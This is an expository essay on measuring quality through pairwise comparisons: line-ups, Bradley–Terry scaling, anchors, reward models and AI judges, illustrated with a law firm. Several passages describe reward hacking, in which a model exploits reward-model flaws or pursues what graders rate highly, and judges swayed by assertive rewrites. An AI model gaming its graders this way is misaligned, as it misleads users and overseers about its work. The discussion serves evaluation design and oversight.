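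The size of a gap is also hard to interpret, because the model estimates it from how consistently partners choose one memo over another. They may choose very consistently even when the difference hardly matters to the client.

### Line-ups without the culprit

Police line-ups show the risk of picking the best option when none is right. A witness looks at a suspect among several *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent. If the police suspect the wrong person, the culprit isn't there, and the witness should reject the whole line-up.

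In 1984, the psychologist Gary Wells suggested why witnesses often fail to reject a lineup that doesn't include the culprit. As McAdoo and Gronlund (2016) describe his idea in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, witnesses make a *relative judgement*, choosing whoever in the lineup most resembles their memory of the culprit. One person will always be the closest match, even when the culprit is absent.

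*Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which Wells and colleagues staged a crime for 200 witnesses and warned them all that the culprit might not be in the line-up. Of the 100 witnesses whose line-up included him, 54% identified him, 25% picked an innocent person and 21% picked nobody. For the other 100, the researchers removed him and did not replace him. If everyone who would have identified him had noticed he was missing, about 75% would have picked nobody. Only 32% did, and the other 68% picked an innocent person.

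Witnesses may still have an absolute standard, picking the best match only if it is close enough to their memory. If that standard is low, the next-best face may also meet it once the culprit is removed from the lineup.

In 1985, Lindsay and Wells tried to discourage relative judgements by showing faces one at a time (a *sequential* line-up) instead of all together (a *simultaneous* one). Correct identifications fell from 58% to 50%, but false ones fell much further, from 43% to 17%. Many police forces in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom later adopted some form of sequential line-up.

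Later research casts doubt on whether sequential line-ups help witnesses tell the guilty from the innocent. Many early studies measured success by the ratio of correct to false identifications. As *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains, this ratio depends on how cautious witnesses are as well as how accurate they are. Suppose a witness sees one face, and the match with memory is on average two standard deviations stronger for a guilty person than for an innocent one. A witness who says yes to any match more than one standard deviation above the innocent average will identify 84% of guilty people and 16% of innocent ones, a ratio of about 5. If the witness instead requires a match two standard deviations above that average, the figures are 50% and 2%, and the ratio rises to about 22 even though the witness's memory is no better.

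Researchers can avoid this problem by estimating *d′* ("d-prime"), the number of standard deviations between the average match for guilty people and the average match for innocent people. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) estimated it for 348 witnesses in real cases in Houston, and got 2.93 for simultaneous line-ups and 2.03 for sequential ones. Nobody knew which of these suspects were guilty, so the figures depend on a statistical model. But the same model also gave a higher figure for simultaneous line-ups (1.96 against 1.69) in a laboratory study of 6,230 people, where the researchers knew who was guilty.

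In both studies, people saw every face even in the sequential line-ups, so they could still pick the best match. Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, analysed sequential line-ups that stop at the first identification. They found little or no difference in how well witnesses could tell the culprit from other people, although their study might have missed a small one. Sequential line-ups mainly made witnesses more cautious.

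One explanation for the simultaneous advantage is that seeing all the faces together helps witnesses discount features that everyone shares. For example, a beard doesn't help a witness identify the culprit if every man in the line-up has one. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, tracked the eyes of 100 students to test one version of this idea. The students did not look less at shared features, and where they looked did not predict their accuracy. They might still have discounted those features while looking at them.

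In Wixted and Mickes's model, a witness finds the best match and then decides whether it is good enough. The evidence suggests that comparing the faces doesn't harm the first step and may help it. But researchers still have to ask the witness whether the best match is good enough. In *A perceptual scaling approach to eyewitness identification*, people who had watched a video of a mock crime saw six faces two at a time and chose which of each pair looked more like the culprit. These choices produce a scale of resemblance, but one of the faces will rank highest even if the culprit is absent.

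### One large gain against two small ones

A ranking can also mislead someone who has to weigh one improvement against another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) studies this problem in language models. Developers often train these models on people's choices between two responses to the same *prompt*, the request a user types.

Suppose two models each answer three prompts. On a medical question, model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes, so A's answer is better by 100 units. Model B's other two answers have slightly better spelling and style, which makes each better by 0.2 units. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better overall by 99.6 units.

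Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can reliably avoid this mistake if it uses only such comparisons. The proof uses two prompts. Suppose model A gives the better answer about medicine and model B gives the better answer about history. Two developers agree on both points, but one cares more about medicine and prefers model A, while the other cares more about history and prefers model B. Both would supply the same comparisons, so a training method that uses only these comparisons must pick the same model for both developers and will be wrong for one. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

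The proof covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't show that people have to give numbers. A developer could ask, "Would you rather correct the medical error or polish the other two answers?" This is still a choice between two options, but it shows which improvement matters more.

Choices between gambles can reveal how much more one improvement matters than another. Someone could choose between a guaranteed improvement in style, worth 0.2 units, and a small chance of correcting the medical error, worth 100 units. If they care only about the average gain, they will switch to the gamble when the chance rises above 0.2%, which shows that the correction is worth 500 times as much to them. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying such choices in future. But few people have a good sense of the difference between a 0.2% chance and a 2% chance, so comparing the improvements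 directly is probably easier.

Developers already use the Bradley–Terry model to turn simple choices into numbers, but the model assumes that people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. Whitfill and Slocum give an example where this assumption fails. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Most training data also contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, which isn't enough to measure how consistently people choose between them.

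Researchers who study perception face the same ambiguity. *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* (Aguilar, Maertens and Vincent, 2026) shows that choices between two stimuli can't separate how different they look from how much the impressions vary. If partners choose memo A over B more consistently than C over D, A and B may differ more in quality, or partners' impressions of them may vary less.

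### Asking what an improvement is worth

To solve this, Whitfill and Slocum ask people for their *willingness to pay*, the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They collected over 25,000 of these judgements from five people, who estimated that naming an amount made each judgement take about 6 to 10% longer. They then divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, so that someone who named large sums would not count for more.

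To test whether the amounts helped, the researchers created pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for people to say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone. The researchers had tried several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so the result may somewhat overstate the benefit.

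They also trained one full language model with the amounts and another without them. The two models favoured the response that people preferred about equally often (51.6% with amounts and 51.1% without). When cases where people would pay more were given more weight, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained with amounts did worse where the responses differed mainly in style, as one would expect if the amounts had shifted its training towards larger problems.

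No money changed hands, so people may have named amounts they would not pay. In a small check, they agreed with one another only about 67% of the time. The experiment with social security numbers also showed that irrelevant information can change the amounts people name.

A law firm could instead ask partners how many hours of a junior lawyer's time would be worth spending to turn memo B into memo A. Partners know what an hour costs, and their answers would show which improvements deserve the most effort. Whitfill and Slocum also tried setting the value of one reference improvement to 1 and asking people to value the others relative to it, which avoids using money.

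### Grading the difference

A partner who can't put a price on an improvement may still be able to say that one memo is "slightly better" or "much better" than another. Reisenzein and Junge (2024), in *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, use such *graded comparisons* to measure feelings. In one study, people saw two disgusting pictures and said which was more disgusting and by how much, using six categories from "just barely noticeably more" to "extremely more".

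The statistical model assumes only that the categories are in order. It estimates the boundaries between them from the data:

- "slightly better" if the perceived difference is between 0 and *t*₁
- "clearly better" if it is between *t*₁ and *t*₂
- "much better" if it is above *t*₂

The jump from "slightly" to "clearly" doesn't have to equal the jump from "clearly" to "much". Across the studies, the resulting scales had an average reliability of 0.95 for individual people, compared with 0.79 for ordinary ratings. Some of this advantage probably comes from comparing each item many times, as in the exam studies.

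*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies the same approach to training language models. Its models predicted the strength of people's preferences to within one category about 85% of the time. This test is lenient, since a prediction of "clearly better" counts as correct when the person said "slightly better".

Grades bring back some scale-use noise, because one partner may say "much better" where another would say "clearly better" for the same difference. The firm could avoid verbal grades by asking which of two differences is larger, such as whether A is better than B by more than C is better than D. In simulations by Aguilar and colleagues, a similar method recovered the true scale well in most cases, even when ordinary choices could not. Its estimates were biased when perceived intensity rose ever more steeply and noise grew quickly with intensity.

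But each of these questions requires a partner to consider three or four memos. Reisenzein and Junge found that graded comparisons were at least as reliable and needed far fewer judgements. Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022) also warn, in *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, that a large difference may look smaller than the sum of the small steps that make it up.

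The firm might also try to infer how strong a preference is without asking. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, 2025) uses quick choices and agreement between people as signs of a strong preference. Both signs are unreliable on their own. For example, a partner may take longer to choose between two memos just because they are long.

None of these methods shows whether a memo is good enough, because "much better" still describes only a difference.

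### Asking whether a memo is acceptable

The simplest way to find out is to show partners some of the memos and ask, "Would you send this to the client?" The firm can then treat each answer as a comparison with an imaginary memo that is only just good enough. If this memo has a latent value of *t*, then

log-odds that a partner accepts A = v_A − t

Suppose partners say yes to memo B three times out of ten. B's score is 0 and the log-odds of a 30% chance are −0.85, so *t* is 0.85. Memo A, with a score of 1.38, then has a 63% chance of a yes, and memo C, with −0.84, has a 16% chance. Partners would usually send any memo that scores above 0.85. Ten answers about one memo would leave *t* very uncertain, so the firm should ask about several memos near the borderline.

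The formula assumes that these answers are as noisy as the comparisons. It also assumes that all partners have the same standard, which may be wrong. A yes-or-no answer is a rating with only two points, and the eye specialists used different cutoffs for diagnosis even though they ranked the photographs similarly. If each partner gives enough answers, the firm can estimate a separate *t* for each. It then has to decide whose standard to use, which more data can't settle.

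### Tying a ranking to a scale

If the firm wants absolute scores and not just a pass mark, it can use *anchors*, which are items whose absolute scores are already agreed. Two anchors are enough to convert the latent values estimated from comparisons into absolute scores, assuming the conversion is linear. A single anchor would fix the position of the scale, but not how many points each unit of latent value is worth.

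Suppose experts agree that memo A deserves a 4 out of 5 and memo C a 2. Their scores are 1.38 − (−0.84) = 2.22 units apart, so each unit corresponds to 2/2.22 = 0.90 marks. Memo B is 0.84 units above C, so its mark is 2 + 0.84 × 0.90, or about 2.8.

Now suppose the experts agree that A is only a 2 and C is a 1. Each unit is worth 1/2.22 = 0.45 marks, and B gets about 1.4.

| Memo | Score from comparisons | Mark if A is a 4 and C a 2 | Mark if A is a 2 and C a 1 |
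|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.38 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| C | −0.84 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If the pass mark is 3, memo A passes in the first case and no memo passes in the second, although the comparisons are the same. Any error in the experts' marks for A and C also carries over to B.

Anchors can come from separate judgements to the ranking. Reisenzein and Junge suggest including an item with no emotional effect, such as a neutral picture, to mark the zero point. Legal memos have no equivalent zero point, but a law firm could include an old memo that its partners agree was barely fit to send.

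Zhao and colleagues used anchors to combine their experts' comparisons of Chinese paintings with the same experts' ratings. For each category of painting and each quality, they worked as follows:

1. **Choose the anchors.** They looked for two paintings at each of levels 2, 3 and 4, picking those on which the experts' ratings differed least. They left out levels 1 and 5 to avoid problems at the ends of the scale. Some groups had too few suitable paintings, so the number of anchors ranged from three to six.
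2. **Set a target for each anchor.** On the Elo scale, which they used to score the comparisons, they placed neighbouring levels 400 points apart.
3. **Update the scores.** Every painting started at 1,500 points and gained or lost points with each comparison. Comparisons that involved an anchor changed the scores less.
4. **Pull the anchors back.** After going through all the comparisons, they moved each anchor 15% of the way back to its target. An anchor 100 points too high would drop by 15 points.
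5. **Repeat.** They did this 150 times, gradually reducing the size of the updates.
6. **Convert to marks.** They used an S-shaped curve, which keeps every mark between 1 and 5:

mark = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b))

Here *q* is the painting's Elo score. The researchers chose *a* and *b* to fit the anchors from all the groups together.

To check the result, they also scored the paintings with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two methods' marks differed by an average of 0.157 on the five-point scale with anchors and 0.282 without. These figures measure disagreement between the methods, not how far either is from the paintings' true quality. Both methods used the same anchors, so a badly chosen anchor could have skewed both in the same way. The difference also depended on the spacing of the target levels, falling from 0.185 when they were 350 points apart to 0.142 at 450.

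The anchors did not improve the agreement between the two methods' rankings, which correlated at 0.995 with anchors and 0.999 without. The anchors therefore mattered only for the level and spread of the marks.

The number of anchors had a similar effect when the researchers trained a computer model to score paintings. Using five anchors instead of ten hardly changed how well the model ranked the paintings, but it lowered the correlation between the model's marks and the experts' combined marks from 0.695 to 0.565. Using 15 was no better than using ten.

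Good anchors may be hard to find, since all five experts gave the same rating in only 5.7% of cases. The firm's partners could discuss a few memos until they agree on a mark for each, but they should do this after the comparisons so that the discussion doesn't influence their choices.

The firm should also keep one agreed memo out of the calculation as a test. If the partners think memo B deserves a 3 and the line through A and C gives it 2.8, the scale is probably sound. If they think B deserves a 1.5, the comparisons are too imprecise, the anchors are wrong, or a straight line doesn't fit.

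### Comparing separate sets

Anchors can also connect sets of items that nobody has compared with each other. Suppose the firm compares a new batch of memos each year and always includes the same four old memos. If those four average 0.8 points lower on this year's scale than on last year's, adding 0.8 to each of this year's scores puts both batches on the same scale. If one old memo has shifted far more than the others, the partners may have changed their minds about what makes a memo good, and the firm should find out why before relying on the adjustment. It should also check that the gaps between the old memos are similar in both years, because a more consistent panel will produce larger gaps.

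Every memo must be linked to an anchor, directly or through other memos. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (Kułakowski, Pustelnik and Szybowski, 2026) sets this condition for a method in which experts say how many times better one item is than another. If an anchor is worth 10 and an expert thinks a new item is 1.5 times as good, that judgement suggests a value of 15. Comparing the item with a second anchor might suggest 18. The method finds the values that best fit all the judgements and calculates a confidence interval for each, which shows when two items are too close to rank.

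Using the same anchors in every set is safer than using different anchors that have the same mark. The painting study put all three categories on one five-point scale, although a different panel judged each category. If the landscape panel was more lenient, its 4 might be equivalent to another panel's 3, and the anchors would make every landscape's mark too high relative to the other categories. A law firm with separate panels for litigation and corporate memos can avoid this by having both panels judge a few of the same memos.

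## Using expert comparisons to train and oversee AI systems

Experts can read only a small share of what an AI system produces. If a law firm has AI draft thousands of memos a year, its partners may have time to compare a few hundred. Developers can use those comparisons to train the system to write drafts that partners would prefer. The firm can also use the comparisons to check the system's work, or an automatic judge that evaluates the drafts partners never see.

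### How a choice becomes a training signal

The usual training method goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues. They wanted to train AI on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. A person watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because in some tasks people found comparisons easier to give, and they were about as useful for learning what people wanted.

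They also chose comparisons because, in simulated robot tasks, a model that learnt to predict choices worked much better than one that learnt to predict scores. This was true even when the scores came from the task's exact scoring rule and not from a person. Scores probably did worse because they varied greatly in size, which made them hard to predict. In video games, neither format was consistently better.

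Developers now train language models in a similar way:

1. People choose between two answers to the same prompt.
2. Developers use the choices to train a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score.
3. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

The Novartis network that scored molecules was a reward model in all but name. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If *r* is the score that the model gives an answer, training reduces this quantity:

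loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

Suppose a partner prefers draft A to draft B, but the reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.5. The loss is 1.31, and it falls to 0.31 if training reverses the two scores. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so a reward model's scores have no natural zero either.

Reward models are usually trained on far fewer comparisons per answer than the firm collected per memo in its exercise with 40 memos. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts them with a public contest in which 130 chatbots took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. That is an average of over 26,000 per chatbot, enough to estimate a separate score for each. In training data, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so a reward model has to learn which features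 chosen answers tend to have and use them to score answers nobody has compared. If partners tend to pick longer drafts, the model can easily learn to score drafts by length.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, since that is enough to pick the best of several drafts. But the order is not enough when a change in training improves some answers and makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum prove this for comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in limiting comparisons to the same prompt, so developers could also ask people to compare answers to different prompts.

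The third step is the riskiest, because it rewards the language model for exploiting any mistake in the reward model. If the reward model slightly overrates confident drafts, training will produce more and more confident drafts, whether or not the law in them is right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains of a similar problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of November 2026. He finds it very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but such training would produce this kind of fault.

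### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

The choice between ratings and comparisons can change what a reward model learns. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people judge answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early language model. People rated single answers from 1 to 7 and also compared pairs of answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the ratings into choices between answers.

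The two formats gave the same result for 41% of 500 pairs. This is low, because chance alone would have produced about 33% agreement, given how often each format gave each result. In 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in the remaining 14% they gave opposite winners.

Much of the conflict between ratings and comparisons could be ordinary disagreement rather than an effect of the format. When three people had compared a pair, a fourth person's choice matched their majority verdict only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. The conflicting pairs also tended to be close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely. To separate the format's effect from ordinary disagreement, the researchers would have needed to know how often people contradict themselves when they judge the same pair twice in the same format.

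Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the judging format affects which trained model looks better. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo because human judgements cost too much at that scale. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the best one. People then judged the chosen answers against a stronger model's, either by comparing or by rating. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points.

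| What the reward model learnt from | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

A developer would conclude that comparisons are twice as good for training if they evaluated by comparing, but would see no advantage if they evaluated by rating, since a difference of 0.7 points means little with 553 prompts. An evaluation in the same format as the training data may make the result look better than it is. The firm should therefore evaluate drafts in the way people will use them, which for a client means reading one memo with no alternative beside it.

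Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared the two kinds of training data more closely by collecting both for the same answers. Human annotators read two answers to a prompt and rated each from 1 to 5. They then chose the better one, with no option to call a tie, and said whether it was "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The researchers trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same language model. They tested these models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score one answer above another.

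| Training data | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Choices without their strength | 91.5 |
| Choices weighted by their strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| The same, with a final adjustment of the model | 94.1 |

The weighting multiplies the loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". When preferences were weighted this way, models trained on choices did about as well as models trained on ratings. A model trained on both did best, and in October 2024 it led a public leaderboard of more than 140 reward models.

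These annotators had rated both answers just before comparing them, so their choices were not independent of their ratings. The strength of their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in their helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators' combined judgement still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparing the answers revealed differences that did not show up on a five-point scale, as it did with the Chinese paintings.

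### AI systems as judges

Developers often replace human annotators with an *AI judge*, a language model that compares or scores outputs. AI judges are quick and cheap, but the reasons to expect reliable comparisons from people may not apply to them.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily irrelevant features distract AI judges. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then told another language model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts or correcting its errors. The judge then evaluated the pair again.

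When judges compared the answers, they switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the order flipped in only about 9%. The three styles were about equally distracting, and the result was similar for all four judges:

| AI judge | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 32.8% | 9.3% |
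| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 32.3% | 8.9% |

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether scores flip less only because they are too coarse to register much. They used prompts with formatting rules that a program can verify, such as a set number of paragraphs. When two answers followed every rule and differed only in style, judges gave them identical scores 85 to 93% of the time, but judges who compared the same answers called a tie only 2 to 7% of the time. When one answer broke some rules but sounded assertive, scoring still reliably identified the better answer, so the scores were fine enough to separate good answers from bad ones. Comparing became much less accurate, especially if the answer broke only one or two rules.

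A side-by-side comparison cancels out whatever two answers have in common. This helps when it removes the effect of a judge's leniency. But if the answers are equally good, their quality cancels out too, and a judge who has to pick a winner will probably choose based on style.

The researchers also showed how someone could exploit this. When they made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on scores. The flip rates may be out of date, though, because all four judges are open models from 2024 and much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

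Comparing worked better in a more recent study of advice on personal problems. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to find which of several replies was closest in approach to one written by a person. "Approach" covered two qualities, how comforting or challenging the reply was and how far it supported a realistic, independent decision. They tried two methods on 300 situations, with six candidate replies for each. In one, the judge scored every reply separately on both qualities, and the researchers calculated which candidate was closest to the human reply. In the other, the judge saw a candidate beside the human reply and estimated the difference directly.

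When two AI judges scored each candidate separately, they agreed 75% of the time about which of two candidates was closer. Comparing the two directly raised their agreement to 88% and the correlation between their preferences from 0.36 to 0.71.

Kumar and colleagues measured agreement, while Tripathi and colleagues measured resistance to one kind of error. Two judges that both overrate assertive answers would still agree closely. Tripathi and colleagues' judges also had to pick an overall winner, while Kumar and colleagues' judges had a fixed reference and two named qualities to look for, so style was less likely to affect their choices. It seems safest to use an AI judge for comparisons only when the question is narrow, and to test it with deliberate distractions first.

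Kumar and colleagues also measured the effect of optimising for one judge's approval. One AI judge picked the best of 64 replies, and a second judge scored the same picks. On the second judge's scores, the improvement in general quality was 56% as large as on the first's, and the improvement in approach was only 28% as large, so most of the apparent gain in approach was specific to the first judge. The gap between the judges grew with the number of replies to choose from.

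The two AI judges did agree about a later training run that rewarded quality. The first judge's average score rose from 5.10 to 5.48 and the second's from 5.05 to 5.46. But when 159 people assessed the researchers' best model, they expected its advice to be more helpful in the long term than the original model's and also saw more potential for harm, even though the training had rewarded replies that the AI judge considered less harmful.

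Developers can reduce their dependence on a single AI judge by having several vote, although voting can't correct an error that all the judges share. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used votes from several AI judges to place items on a scale. They found that 50 to 60 comparisons per item were enough, a number few experts could supply. They then trained a small model to score new items without further comparisons.

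### Judging research without an answer key

People are most tempted to use AI judges where experts can't write down the standard they apply, because then no program can check the work. AI safety research is one such area, and its researchers often have to choose a project long before anyone can know whether it will help.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models share experienced researchers' judgement of such projects. A language model wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, four for each question. They scored every proposal from 1 to 5, said how confident they were, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

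The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Models compare the two proposals, but the correct answers come from the researchers' ratings. Using ratings made it possible to pair proposals written for different questions, which the researchers had never seen side by side.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Most other models did no better than chance (50%). With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

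General ability does not seem to give a model this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance.

The human figure of 77% is also an estimate, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore took one score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion, sometimes from two different people, and checked which was higher. The estimate is probably slightly too low, because some people score more leniently than others. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

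The models failed partly because they often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, which the written instructions told both people and models not to do. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That figure and its overall score imply that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

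Fable 5 scored 60% when it compared proposals and 58% when it rated them one at a time, so the format made little difference and neither format made up for whatever judgement it lacked. When the two proposals swapped places, some models' estimates of the chance that a given proposal was better also changed by up to 25 percentage points.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web. This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of considered opinion. The short time may also help explain why the researchers agreed so little at first.

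Experts can judge finished work more directly. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and completed them, for example by writing a legal brief or a care plan. Other experts from the same occupation then compared a professional's version with an AI model's, without being told which was which, and said which was better or that they were equally good.

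This design gives the comparisons a reference point, because a model that wins as often as it loses does work about as good as a professional's. That is more informative than a win over another model. The result still depends on how good the professional's version was, and an expert may recognise AI writing from its style. Experts took so long to judge the work that OpenAI also built an AI judge. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between the experts themselves. An AI judge can agree closely with experts on some work but not on other work, so a firm can't assume that a good result elsewhere applies to its own memos.

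### What experts' disagreement means for the target

If experts disagree, no AI judge can match all their labels. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, and that all researchers are equally likely to pick it. If two of them agree 77% of the time, each picks the better one about 87% of the time. A judge that always picked the better proposal would therefore match a researcher's label about 87% of the time. A model that matched well over 87% of the labels would probably have learnt the researchers' personal habits.

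The calculation treats every disagreement as a mistake, and many are not. Baig and colleagues sorted the reasons for disagreement in recordings of the researchers' discussions:

| Reason | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will work more widely | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
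| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| The proposal confused both researchers | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Discussion can correct a misreading, and more judgements will average it out, but neither will necessarily make two researchers value the same things. A label that averages their views may not represent what anyone thinks. Shi and colleagues describe a request for help with secretly favouring job applicants from prestigious universities. People's ratings of how harmful it was covered the whole range from 0 to 100 and averaged about 51, so a system that learns to predict the average learns very little about any individual's opinion.

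Developers often handle disagreement between annotators by discarding the data on which they disagree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, agreement was only moderate at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which those three differed widely, which raised agreement to 0.84. Dropping the pairs without a clear overall winner, 22% of the total, raised it to 0.88. The cleaner data are better for training, but the higher figure covers only the data that were kept, so it doesn't show that annotators agree more.

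Baig and colleagues also filtered their data. Before discussion, researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement afterward was 49% across all levels of confidence. Among researchers who reported strong confidence after discussion, it was 68%. Also requiring a gap of at least two points raised this to 83%, though on only about 20 pairs.

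A system trained only on clear cases may behave unpredictably on disputed ones, and a test made of clear cases will not reveal this. The firm should therefore keep the disputed pairs, record which partner made each choice, and test its AI judge on clear and disputed pairs separately. If the partners disagree because they follow two schools of thought, they have to decide which one the system should follow.

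### A design for one kind of memo

Suppose the firm uses an AI system to draft memos to corporate clients and wants to train and oversee it with comparisons from eight partners. Each partner judges 25 pairs a month, which takes a little over three hours at eight minutes a pair. The 200 judgements could be divided like this:

| Use | Pairs per month | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs for training, one partner each | 120 | 120 |
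| Held-out pairs for testing AI judges, two partners each | 20 | 40 |
| Earlier pairs, repeated with the sides swapped | 20 | 20 |
| Pairs with a known answer | 20 | 20 |

**Blind pairs of similar length.** The firm chooses two drafts that answer the same client question and differ in length by less than 10%, removes any sign of who or what wrote them, and places them on random sides. Hiding the source stops partners from favouring a colleague's work or a particular system's. Matching the length stops them from rewarding length itself, which may have happened with the lawyers in JudgmentBench. Partners may still reward a confident tone, so some of the pairs with a known answer should contain a sound draft and a flawed one rewritten to sound more assertive. The firm should also track the average length of all drafts, because matched pairs can't show whether the system's drafts are getting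 longer.

**A "neither is acceptable" option** catches flaws that both drafts share. Without this option, if both omit the same filing deadline, one of them will still win, and the reward model will learn that a memo without the deadline is good. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators a similar option, "neither response is valid", and left those judgements out of the training data. The firm should do the same, but it should also count these judgements and have the partner note what is missing, since they are its only regular measure of whether drafts are good enough. A draft can rank highly without being good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that the group expects of its employees, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

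**Strength of preference.** Partners say whether the better draft is slightly better, better or much better. This catches a system that improves its style while making more serious errors. Suppose partners judge a new version's draft slightly better in 14 of 20 pairs, and the other draft much better in the remaining six. The new version wins 70% of the pairs, but if "slightly better" counts for 1 point and "much better" for 3, it gains 14 points and loses 18. The weights are arbitrary and partners will use the grades differently, so someone should also read every draft that lost to a much better one.

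Once the partner's choice is final, the software asks for a sentence explaining it. The explanation can reveal that the partner misread a draft or misunderstood the question. Asking afterwards keeps the search for reasons from affecting that choice. Because people's accounts of their own reasons can be wrong, the firm should treat them as clues and test whether training on them helps before relying on it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a reward model trained to write out the annotators' reasons before choosing scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0.

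Partners see some earlier pairs again, a month or more later and with the sides swapped. This reveals careless judging and a preference for one side. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, which could reflect such a preference or better second answers. How often partners repeat their earlier choices also shows how much agreement the firm can expect from an AI judge.

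**Cases with known outcomes** reveal mistakes that all the partners make, which checking for agreement would miss. The firm can use old matters where a court has since decided the question, or drafts with a planted error, as in its trial of the two formats. When results arrive sooner, an organisation can measure them directly. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI designs experiments, has at least two human experts attempt each task with the same computing budget as the AI, and uses the best human attempt as the standard.

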